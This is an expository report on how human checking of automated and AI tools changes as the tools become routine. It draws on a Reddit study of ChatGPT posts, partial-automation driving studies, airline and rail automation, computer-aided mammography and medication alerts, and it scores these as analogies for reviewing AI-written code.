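### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

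In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) looked for domestication on a much larger scale, analyzing 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. Software identified recurring topics, and a language model labeled each post. The table gives the share of posts on some of those topics.

| Topic | January 2023 | November 2025 |
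|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Predictions about future development or capabilities | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Mentions of Google or Google search | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| False or fabricated information | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Hallucinations | 0.2% | 1.4% |

These measures reflect what people thought was worth posting about. Programming posts could become rarer because programming with ChatGPT has become unremarkable, or because programmers have moved to more specialized forums. Dai and colleagues see both as signs of routine use.

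Requests for help changed in a way that fits the theory of infrastructure. In January 2023, 61% of them asked how to use ChatGPT or sought guidance. By November 2025 that share had fallen to 26%, while the share complaining that it was not working as expected had grown from 17% to 32%.

The rise in posts about false information counts against the simple idea that people stop noticing errors once a tool is ordinary. But part of the rise may come from people learning the word "hallucination," since on the fitted trend, posts about hallucinations grew eightfold while posts about false or fabricated information grew only 1.3-fold. People also post only about errors they noticed, so the figures can't show what share of errors people catch.

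The posts also don't track individuals as they get used to ChatGPT. About half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before. The study is therefore better evidence of how a community's conversation changed than of how any member's habits changed. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the public.

### When the checking moves elsewhere

As a tool becomes routine, people may leave checking to a rule, a colleague or another program. Many Claude Code users did this after its default changed. Each person then checks less, but the system as a whole may catch more errors or fewer.

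With two checks in place, an error gets through only if both miss it. If *d₁* and *d₂* are their catch rates and they miss errors independently, then:

**combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)**

Suppose an editor catches 70% of the errors in AI-translated manuals. A second, equally careful editor would raise the combined rate to 91%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 40%, the combined rate is 64%, which is worse than one careful editor working alone. The second editor helps only if each still catches more than about 45%.

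The total can also improve while the most expensive errors get worse. For example, an accounts clerk checks the amounts that an AI system reads from invoices and catches 70 of every 100 errors. Her company then adds a program that compares each amount with the purchase order, and it catches all 80 of the errors on invoices that have one. The clerk relaxes and now catches only 4 of the 20 errors on the other invoices, even though the total caught has risen to 84.

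| Errors that get through, per 100 | Clerk alone | Clerk and program |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices with a purchase order | 24 | 0 |
| Invoices without one | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 16 |

A researcher who watched only the clerk would conclude that oversight had collapsed, while one who counted only the total would conclude that it was almost twice as good as before. The company now loses more money than when the clerk worked alone if an error on an invoice without a purchase order costs more than 2.4 times as much as an error on an invoice with one.

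Rules can keep a check going after the original worry has faded. A pharmacy that requires a second signature on each AI-prepared label will keep getting signatures for years, but the second pharmacist may stop reading the labels.

Using a second AI to check the first works only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If both learned the same wrong dose from the same websites, they will agree on it, and their agreement is little evidence that the dose is right.

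An automated check can also become infrastructure. If an update stops the purchase-order program from reading one supplier's invoices, the payments may still go out on time, so a clerk who has come to rely on the program has no reason to look at those invoices more closely.

### What the theory leaves open

Domestication theory explains how routines form and what a technology comes to mean to people, but not how often or how quickly routines form. Most of its evidence comes from interviews and observation. The original project produced 20 family case studies, most of them hard for outsiders to obtain, and Haddon reports that each of his studies of a particular group or technology took about a year. Researchers using these methods could find that a family had put its allergy list in a drawer, but not how many families do so or how soon.

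The theory also doesn't imply that checking must decline. People can make a check part of their routine along with the tool, as the parents do if they always read the ingredients aloud. This flexibility makes the theory weak at prediction, because a researcher could use domestication to explain either a decline in checking or its persistence. Haddon acknowledges that domestication studies have mostly asked how people manage technologies and have paid less attention to the consequences. The theory is more useful for deciding what to ask, such as who does the checking and at what time of day, than for forecasting a catch rate.

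Another difficulty is that early domestication research dealt largely with household objects that stayed much the same after people bought them. A television set showed new programs every night, but it kept working the same way. AI products change how they work, sometimes after people have built habits around them. In 2023, a series of fixes and algorithmic updates significantly changed how the chatbot Replika responded. In *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots*, Nagy and Neff analyzed posts from a Reddit community of Replika users and found that the users developed strategies for "re-domesticating" it. Nagy and Neff call Replika a quasi-domesticated object because users constantly have to find new ways to fit it back into their lives.

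Something similar happened to ChatGPT's users when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Over the next week, the forum that Dai and colleagues studied received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. About 27% of that week's posts expressed frustration with the product version, objected to the removal of the older GPT-4o model or complained about missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment.

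These studies tracked reactions to updates and did not measure how people check the tool's output. An update that people notice may make them cautious again, as they were when the tool was new. If they don't notice it, they will keep checking in the way that suited the previous version. Whether they notice probably depends on what they use the tool for. In the Reddit data, posts about companionship with ChatGPT were more than twice as likely as the average post to mention a recent decline in quality, while posts about using it for therapy were only about a third as likely. A companion's change of tone shows in almost every reply. If an update made the family's dinner planner worse at recognizing ingredients that contain peanuts, its menus would look just as good as before.

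## What cars with partial automation show

Studies of how people domesticate technology seldom measure how closely users check it. Researchers have measured this directly in cars by filming drivers for weeks or months as they supervised a system that did much of the driving. Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, so the car both steers and controls its speed. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

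Driving a partially automated car is probably the closest well-measured precedent for supervising an AI tool. The system works most of the time, the person's job is to notice when it doesn't, and there is usually something more tempting to do than watch it. Most drivers also drive by hand some of the time, so researchers can compare the same person's attention with and without the automation.

### Did Tesla drivers stay vigilant?

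In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported that drivers stayed alert while using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. They reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations," which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people examined each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver had done so in every case.

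Fridman and colleagues call this "functional vigilance." As The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* explains, the term covers both noticing critical signals and judging when to supervise the car and when to drive it. A driver who answers a text on an empty road and looks up well before the next junction could therefore count as vigilant.

The study could not detect cases where a driver failed to notice a hazard and Autopilot happened to handle it, because there was no disengagement to review. The data also included no crashes. Even a perfect record in 8,729 situations is statistically compatible with drivers responding too late about once in every 2,900, which could mean many late responses across a whole fleet.

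According to The Drive, Fridman and colleagues acknowledged that Tesla owners are unusually comfortable with technology, that the sample had no teenage drivers, and that problems might appear over longer periods. They also suggested that Autopilot's flaws may have helped keep drivers alert. If so, drivers could become less vigilant as updates make the system more reliable. The article, by a longtime critic of Tesla's safety claims, adds that the researchers recruited some owners through online forums and that people who borrowed MIT's cars had passed background checks and received more training than most buyers do.

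The article also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, which he blamed on complacency. This is weak evidence that experience makes drivers less safe. Experienced users probably drive most Autopilot miles, so they would have most of the accidents even if their risk per mile were the same as a beginner's.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), a later study from MIT, analyzed where drivers looked on 290 occasions when they turned Autopilot off in non-critical highway driving. ScienceAlert reports that 22% of off-road glances lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% with it off. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 190 feet in two seconds.

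The same team's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* studied 16 Tesla owners. As soon as they switched on Autopilot, they looked down and at the center console more often, and the share of hands-free driving rose by 32%. If their attention had worn out during the drive, the change would have been more gradual, so they had probably formed these habits earlier.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the 2019 result. Drivers may look away on quiet stretches and look back in time for hazards they can foresee, such as a merging lane. They are less likely to respond in time if something unexpected appears while they are looking away.

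### Owners and borrowers

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) compares two groups of drivers whom the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute filmed between 2016 and 2018. Thirty people drove their own cars for about a year, and 120 people each borrowed a car for four weeks.

When both systems were on, the owners had 80% higher odds of doing something else that occupied their eyes or hands than when they drove manually. This means the frequency rose by less than 80%. If an owner did this in 20% of the video samples from manual driving, for example, the figure with both systems on would be about 31%.

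The borrowers, by contrast, did more secondary tasks and spent more time looking away from the road when they drove manually. A researcher who studied only the borrowers might have concluded that partial automation makes drivers more attentive.

The AAA Foundation suggests that the borrowers were still in a "novelty phase," in which people learn and test the systems, and that over-reliance may develop later. But the groups differed in more than experience. The borrowers had received detailed training, while the owners had no formal orientation. The owners had also chosen their cars, which had different systems from the borrowed ones. People may also take more care in a car that belongs to someone else. No driver moved from one group to the other, so the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from these differences.

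The borrowers were less distracted with the systems on, but after adjustment for how much they drove in each mode, they had significantly more safety-critical events, such as near-crashes. The foundation suggests they may have been exploring what the systems could do. They were speeding in 19% of samples with both systems on, compared with 16% with neither, and showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4%, compared with 3.4%. The owners sped less with the systems on, and their rate of safety-critical events did not differ significantly.

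The evidence that automation was more dangerous for the borrowers is uncertain. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road safety regulator, appears to describe the same 120 people but found no significant link between automation and crashes or near-crashes. Both reports count 24 events with automation on, so their results probably differ because they compared those events with different samples of manual driving.

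Russell and colleagues counted 13 events in about 70,000 miles with both systems on and 7 in about 42,000 miles of manual driving above 40 miles per hour. One more near-crash during manual driving would have made its rate the higher of the two.

Their report also shows how novelty can produce a misleading trend. Four warnings in the first week, when drivers were deliberately keeping their hands off the wheel to see what the car would do, made the borrowers seem to get about 10% faster at putting their hands back on after a warning. The trend disappeared when the researchers removed those cases. As the month went on, the borrowers also did not become more likely to misuse the systems or to be doing something else just before a warning. This is evidence that attention can hold up for four weeks, at least among trained drivers.

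### Following the same drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, worked with MIT to follow drivers from their first day with a borrowed car. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who were given a Volvo with Pilot Assist, the company's partial automation. As the trial went on, the volunteers became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. With adaptive cruise control alone, which left them to steer, they were no more likely to do either than when driving manually.

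*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analyzed those ten drivers again (group A), along with two new groups (B and C). The table shows the share of highway driving time the drivers spent on activities such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
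| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Both groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, like the borrowers at Virginia Tech, and then became more distracted with it. This supports the idea of a novelty phase better than the comparison of owners and borrowers does, because the same people drove the same cars throughout.

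However, these percentages are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes and spent about nine of those minutes on other activities. With so few minutes, a single long activity by one driver, such as eating breakfast, could account for much of the increase.

Drivers who stopped using Pilot Assist may also have affected the averages, as people who quit an AI tool can. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried it cautiously and then decided not to keep using it.

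Group C was distracted from the start, for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist. These drivers had newer software, and their training emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasized its limits. The researchers had also changed their recruitment criteria, and group C did much more highway driving.

Group C may also have adapted sooner because it used the system more. Its drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while group A's drivers averaged about 16 minutes in the whole month. If habits depend on hours of use, group C's cautious phase may have lasted only a few days, and a two-week average would hide it. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), similarly suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead to distraction sooner.

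Some of the change may come from getting used to the car. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) spent six to eight weeks following 30 people who were new to automation. The drivers did more secondary tasks as time went on, but the increase was similar whether or not the automation was on. Group C in the Volvo study also became more distracted when driving manually. Without data on manual driving, researchers might have attributed all of the increase to automation.

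Other results from Strayer and colleagues do suggest that people supervised the automation less closely with practice. The cars issued more warnings over time, and drivers reported feeling more comfortable without close monitoring. A test of mental workload also indicated that drivers paid less attention to driving with automation after six weeks than they had at first, though only on the easier of two stretches of highway. But the same test suggested that drivers may pay more attention with automation than without it, and they used automation less when driving was more demanding.

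### Learning to satisfy the sensor

Many cars with partial automation try to detect when the driver stops paying attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to one such system during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car had a sensor that registered small movements of the steering wheel, and if it registered none for a while, a reminder flashed on the central screen. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

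| Per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated warnings | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

In the video from around the initial reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and doing other activities each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Someone who saw only the escalated warnings might conclude instead that drivers had become more attentive.

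The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the warnings escalated, and how little they had to do to stop them. In 126 cases, a driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if a system trains drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds," they will do exactly that.

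The sensor also triggered false alarms. In about half of the cases with an initial reminder, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The reminder drew attention away from driving, since drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before it appeared and 56% while it was on the screen.

The warnings still did some good, because drivers let fewer of them escalate. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but 12 of the 16 involved the same driver, so the decline mostly reflects one person's behavior. Longer lapses carry a higher crash risk, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could be an improvement. But as IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out, short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. Mueller and colleagues examined only the periods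 around the reminders, so they could not determine how attentive drivers were over a whole trip.

The Tesla had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time. Eye tracking should be harder to pass without paying attention than a steering-wheel check. A driver who learns to look up every few seconds to pass still sees the road that often, while one who nudges the wheel with a knee may not see it at all. But eye tracking can't detect every lapse in attention, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

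How drivers adapt to driver-monitoring cameras over months or years remains unclear. Much of the earlier research tested the first versions of partial automation, sometimes with drivers who had little experience with the car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* describes a project with Virginia Tech to study newer systems, some of which have better driver monitoring.

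### From distraction to crashes

There is reasonably good evidence that many drivers do more secondary tasks when partial automation is on, especially once they are used to it. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, another study of everyday driving, by Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, found that drivers did such tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the systems were active. But inexperience can also take attention away from the road. Drivers without experience of partial automation took longer over center-console tasks than experienced drivers did.

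The studies differ on how quickly distraction grows. It was high from the first two weeks in group C, rose within a month in groups A and B, and did not clearly rise in four weeks among the borrowers Russell and colleagues studied. With ten drivers in a group, a few people's habits can determine the result. The participants were also volunteers who agreed to let researchers film them, and most came from around Boston or Washington, D.C.

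These studies don't show how much the extra distraction increases crashes. In the AAA Foundation's comparison, secondary tasks did not significantly change the rate of safety-critical events among either owners or borrowers. Drivers may have chosen safe moments to look away, or there may have been too few events to detect an effect.

Detecting such an effect takes a lot of driving. Russell and colleagues recorded about one crash or near-crash for every 6,000 miles of manual driving above 40 miles per hour. If automation raised that rate by half, researchers would need roughly 480,000 miles each of manual and automated driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of significance. Russell and colleagues had less than a tenth of that much manual driving for comparison. Serious crashes are much rarer than near-crashes, so detecting a similar increase in them would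 take even more driving.

Distraction can also increase while crashes fall, if a better system requires the driver to intervene less often. Reagan and colleagues note that eating or using a phone should be safer with the car's support than without it, all else being equal, but nobody has demonstrated this. Federal investigators have found that inattention played a major role in several fatal crashes involving partial automation, so the danger is real, but these crashes don't show how common it is.

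### Where the comparison with AI tools holds

The steering sensor is the most useful precedent for AI tools that require some sign of human review. A hospital might require doctors to open a patient's record before they approve an AI-written summary. After six months, the log could show that they open it every time, even if some have learned to close it a second later. Planting errors in the summaries would better test whether doctors read the record.

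The Volvo results also suggest measuring experience in hours of use. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month may still be new to it after a year, while a developer who uses a coding agent all day may have settled habits by the second week. Researchers who group people only by account age would count the developer as less experienced.

The comparison with cars is weaker when users have time to catch mistakes. When something appears in front of a car, the driver has about one second to react, according to an expert quoted in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*. A lawyer can reread an AI-drafted contract the next morning or ask a colleague to look at it, so a brief lapse in attention does much less harm. The comparison holds better for an agent that can delete files or send payments within seconds.

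Drivers also have more reason to pay attention than many users of AI tools, because their own lives are at risk. Some look away anyway, which is a bad sign for tasks where mistakes harm someone else. Drivers also get clearer feedback than those users, because they can notice when the car drifts out of its lane.

Unlike a driver, who can't hand the job of watching to anyone else while the car is moving, a programmer can leave some of it to automated tests. Filming the programmer would therefore be a poor way to measure oversight.

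## Choosing other past technologies for comparison

Cars are only one precedent, and anyone with a firm view about AI can find others that seem to confirm it. A pessimist might cite a plane crash in which the crew trusted the autopilot, while an optimist might cite the pocket calculator. Such cases are weak evidence because people remember them for how they ended and can easily pick the ones that suit their view.

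### How to choose a comparison

The main safeguard is to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out:

1. Describe the AI use narrowly, as one kind of person doing one task, and write down what you want to predict.
2. List past technologies that gave people a similar job, such as watching a machine or acting on its advice. Ask someone who expects a different answer to add to the list.
3. Compare each technology with the AI use on the six features below, ignoring the outcomes.
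4. Keep the closest matches and look up both the early and the later evidence on them. If none turned out well, add the closest one that did, and disclose why you added it.

Successes take more searching. Investigators write long reports about accidents, but few people study a tool that has worked quietly for thirty years.

The six features are:

- **Visibility of errors:** whether a mistake looks different from a correct result.
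- **Speed of feedback:** how soon the person learns that a decision was wrong.
- **Cost of checking:** how much time and skill it takes to verify a result.
- **Who bears the harm:** the person checking, or someone else.
- **Training:** whether the person learned to do the task without the tool, and whether anyone retests them.
- **Change:** whether the tool keeps working the same way.

### Bainbridge's ironies

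In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) influentially argued that automation undermines the people who supervise it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. She argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over manual control requires skills that deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, but after a long period of only watching, he may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. He also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one, but an operator answering an alarm doesn't have that time. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has already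 gone wrong when he takes over.

Watching an automated system is also hard, and forcing people to watch may not help. Bainbridge noted that operators who are required to keep a log can write down the numbers without taking them in. They also can't check each decision of a computer that works faster and uses more information than they do. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, even though the plant may have installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

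Her point about generations matters most for early evidence. She described a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. Early studies of coding agents have the same weakness if the programmers in them learned to code without AI. Researchers could follow those programmers for ten years and still not learn how well people who trained with the agents catch errors.

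Bainbridge offered reasoning and examples but no measurements of her own, and her argument applies more to some systems than others. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it can do so automatically, so nobody has to take over in a hurry. Similarly, a translator who distrusts an AI draft can throw it away and start again, provided she can still translate. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

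### What airline pilots kept and lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested part of this argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which handles most of the navigation.

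The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with all the flying aids off. Yet when they flew an arrival without the aids, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not significant.

They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. None of them still practiced navigating by radio beacons alone, and only one flew the whole test without using the computer or making a significant navigation error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where to abandon the landing. Three descended below the published minimum altitude.

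Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though another altimeter in the cockpit was working. An AI user might likewise sense that an answer is odd and still act on it. Pilots who said they had practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their regular retraining did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

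The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56). This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, but another possible explanation is that less skilled pilots' minds wander more. Casner and colleagues warn that the good result for hand-eye skills depends on thorough initial training and may not hold if airlines cut back on it, which is the generational problem Bainbridge described.

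### Why flying became safer anyway

Accident investigations provide many examples of automation confusing the people supervising it. Gouraud and colleagues describe an Eastern Airlines crew so absorbed by a warning light that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was descending. Gouraud and colleagues also describe a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, where the pilots set their descent in the wrong units and came down far too steeply. The display did not show which unit they had selected.

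However, fatal accidents per flight became much rarer as such automation spread over the decades. The accident rate alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation. Over the same period, airlines also gained more reliable engines, better simulators and systems for reporting incidents, and they kept two pilots in the cockpit.

The simulator study suggests that redundancy matters a great deal. Casner and colleagues told the copilot not to point out problems or offer advice, and they took away the navigation computer. Fifteen of the 16 pilots then made a significant navigation error. Airliners go astray far less often than that, so computers, copilots and air traffic controllers must normally prevent or catch most such errors. Pilots' own skills can therefore weaken while flying becomes safer.

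An organization that adopts an AI tool may lack these protections. For example, US pilots cannot legally fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity, but no similar rule stops a lawyer from approving an AI-written brief when she has not researched a case by hand for six months.

### A success on the railways

Automatic Route Setting has run on parts of the British rail network for decades. It sets train routes, decides which late train goes first, and can handle every timetabled service on a normal day. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) call it successful in *Understanding Is Key*. They observed experienced signalers at four control centers and asked them how much they trusted the system.

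Signalers rarely switch the automation off completely, but they often overrule it by setting a route first or by blocking it from a section of track. This gives them the regular practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed. They also get quick feedback, since a poor decision soon delays a train. In laboratory studies, people's trust in automation has depended mostly on its reliability and competence, but the signalers' trust depended most on understanding what the system was doing.

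This is good evidence that trained people can stay involved with reliable automation for a long time. It is weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because Balfe and colleagues recorded how signalers spent their time, not how many errors they missed.

### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. US regulators approved the software in 1998, and the early results were encouraging.

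Freer and Ulissey (2001) had radiologists read each mammogram without the software, then immediately look again at the areas it had marked. CancerNetwork reported that the second look found eight more cancers. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (Brem, Baum and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the software would let radiologists find 80 of 123 cancers they had missed, raising their sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, from 75.4% to 91.4%. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read a test set with and without the software, and 17 found more cancers with it.

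Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The benefit did not appear in ordinary practice. At seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, biopsies rose by about a fifth, while cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. In a larger 2011 analysis, summarized in NEJM Clinician, Fenton and colleagues again found no gain in sensitivity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009.

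| Study | Evidence | Cancers found, without → with software | Recalls, without → with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | 12,860 women, each mammogram read twice in a row | 41 → 49 | 6.5% → 7.7% |
| *Comparison of standard and double reading* | Test set of 120 cases, 31 with cancer | 32% → 42% | 17% → 24% (of cases without cancer) |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centers | No change in sensitivity | 8.4% → 8.9% (centers that adopted it) |
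| Lehman and colleagues | 625,625 mammograms at 66 facilities | 87.3% → 85.3% (not significant) | 9.1% → 8.7% (not significant) |

The design of the early studies probably explains part of the discrepancy. When radiologists must finish their own reading before they see the software's marks, the software can do little except add cancers to the count. In ordinary work, a radiologist can read less carefully because she expects the software to mark anything important. The test set also contained cancer in about a quarter of its cases, compared with about five in every 1,000 mammograms that Lehman and colleagues analyzed. A mark is easier to dismiss when almost all marks are false, as one would expect from research on rare targets. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if the software found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, it would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

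Some evidence suggests that radiologists relied on the software too much. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to flag certain visible abnormalities if the software hadn't marked them. Among the 107 radiologists in their own data who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it. But Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used the software for harder cases.

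Fenton suggested another explanation, Pillar reported on HealthManagement.org. Digital mammograms may have improved so much that any benefit from the software became too small to detect. This could help explain the 2015 result, but not the lack of benefit at the seven facilities studied earlier, when most mammograms were still on film.

The early studies were probably misleading mainly because they tested people under unusual conditions. Slow learning is unlikely to be the reason, since Lehman and colleagues' results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software. A longer follow-up under the same unusual conditions might have been just as misleading.

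### The same job with newer software

Newer AI has done much better at the same task. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software estimated the risk, sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas.

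Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

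This evidence is stronger than the early studies of the older software because the trial assigned women at random and tested the whole screening process, but it is still early deployment evidence. The trial enrolled women over only 20 months, so it can't show how carefully Swedish radiologists will read mammograms after ten years with the software.

### Medication alerts

With medication alerts, software checks a person's work. When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn her about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination, and she can override the warning.

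Doctors override most of the alerts they get when entering orders by computer. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Expert reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. A high override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of inattention, and so is Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

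*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be risky for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. If that sample is representative, then of every 100 alerts:

- doctors heeded about 22;
- they overrode about 23 for good reason;
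- they overrode about 55 that they should have heeded.

Even if all 22 of the heeded alerts were justified, doctors heeded only 22 of 77 justified alerts, or about 29%.

Doctors who saw more of these alerts overrode a larger share of them. The override rate averaged 70% among doctors with 20 alerts or fewer over three years, and was 90.5% among those with more. Repetition may have worn down their attention, as it did in the experiments on security warnings. But the two groups were made up of different doctors, and those with many alerts may have treated different kinds of patients. An override could also cause further alerts if the doctor keeps the patient on the drug and the warning returns with the next prescription.

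*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways that alerts could tire people: overload, from too much work and too many uninformative alerts, and desensitization, from getting used to the same alert. The distinction matters for projecting early results because a new alert could fail on its first busy day if overload is the cause, while desensitization would take time to appear.

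Timing and relevance matter too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. One clinician said the alerts did not cause fatigue because they were too poor to rely on.

Override counts can also make doctors look more compliant than they are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert later entered the same order again. The researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, but a simple log of responses would have missed these overrides.

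### Scoring the comparisons

The table scores each past technology from 0 (very different) to 2 (much the same) on its similarity to a task in which a professional programmer reviews an AI agent's code for security flaws before release. Mammography here means the older detection software.

| Feature | Reviewing AI-written code | Airline automation | Rail signaling | Mammography | Medication alerts |
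|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of errors | Low; flawed code often runs normally | 1: instruments show many errors, but automation can mask some | 0: a poor route soon delays a train | 2: a missed cancer leaves no obvious sign | 1: a needless alert may be obvious, but later harm is not |
| Speed of feedback | Months, if ever | 0: seconds or minutes | 0: minutes | 2: often months | 1: varies widely |
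| Cost of checking | High; the programmer must understand the code | 0: often a look at another instrument | 0: watching the screens | 1: a full reading, but of one set of images | 0: often a look at the patient's record |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly customers | 1: passengers and pilots | 2: passengers | 2: patients | 2: patients |
| Training | Skilled, but seldom retested | 1: skilled and regularly retested | 2: experienced specialists | 2: specialist doctors | 2: doctors and other prescribers |
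| Change | Frequent | 0: slow | 0: slow | 1: occasional updates | 1: occasional changes to the rules |
| **Total** | | **3** | **4** | **10** | **7** |

These scores are judgments, and adding them up assumes that all six features matter equally, which nobody has established. But mammography would still be the closest match even if one or two scores changed by a point.

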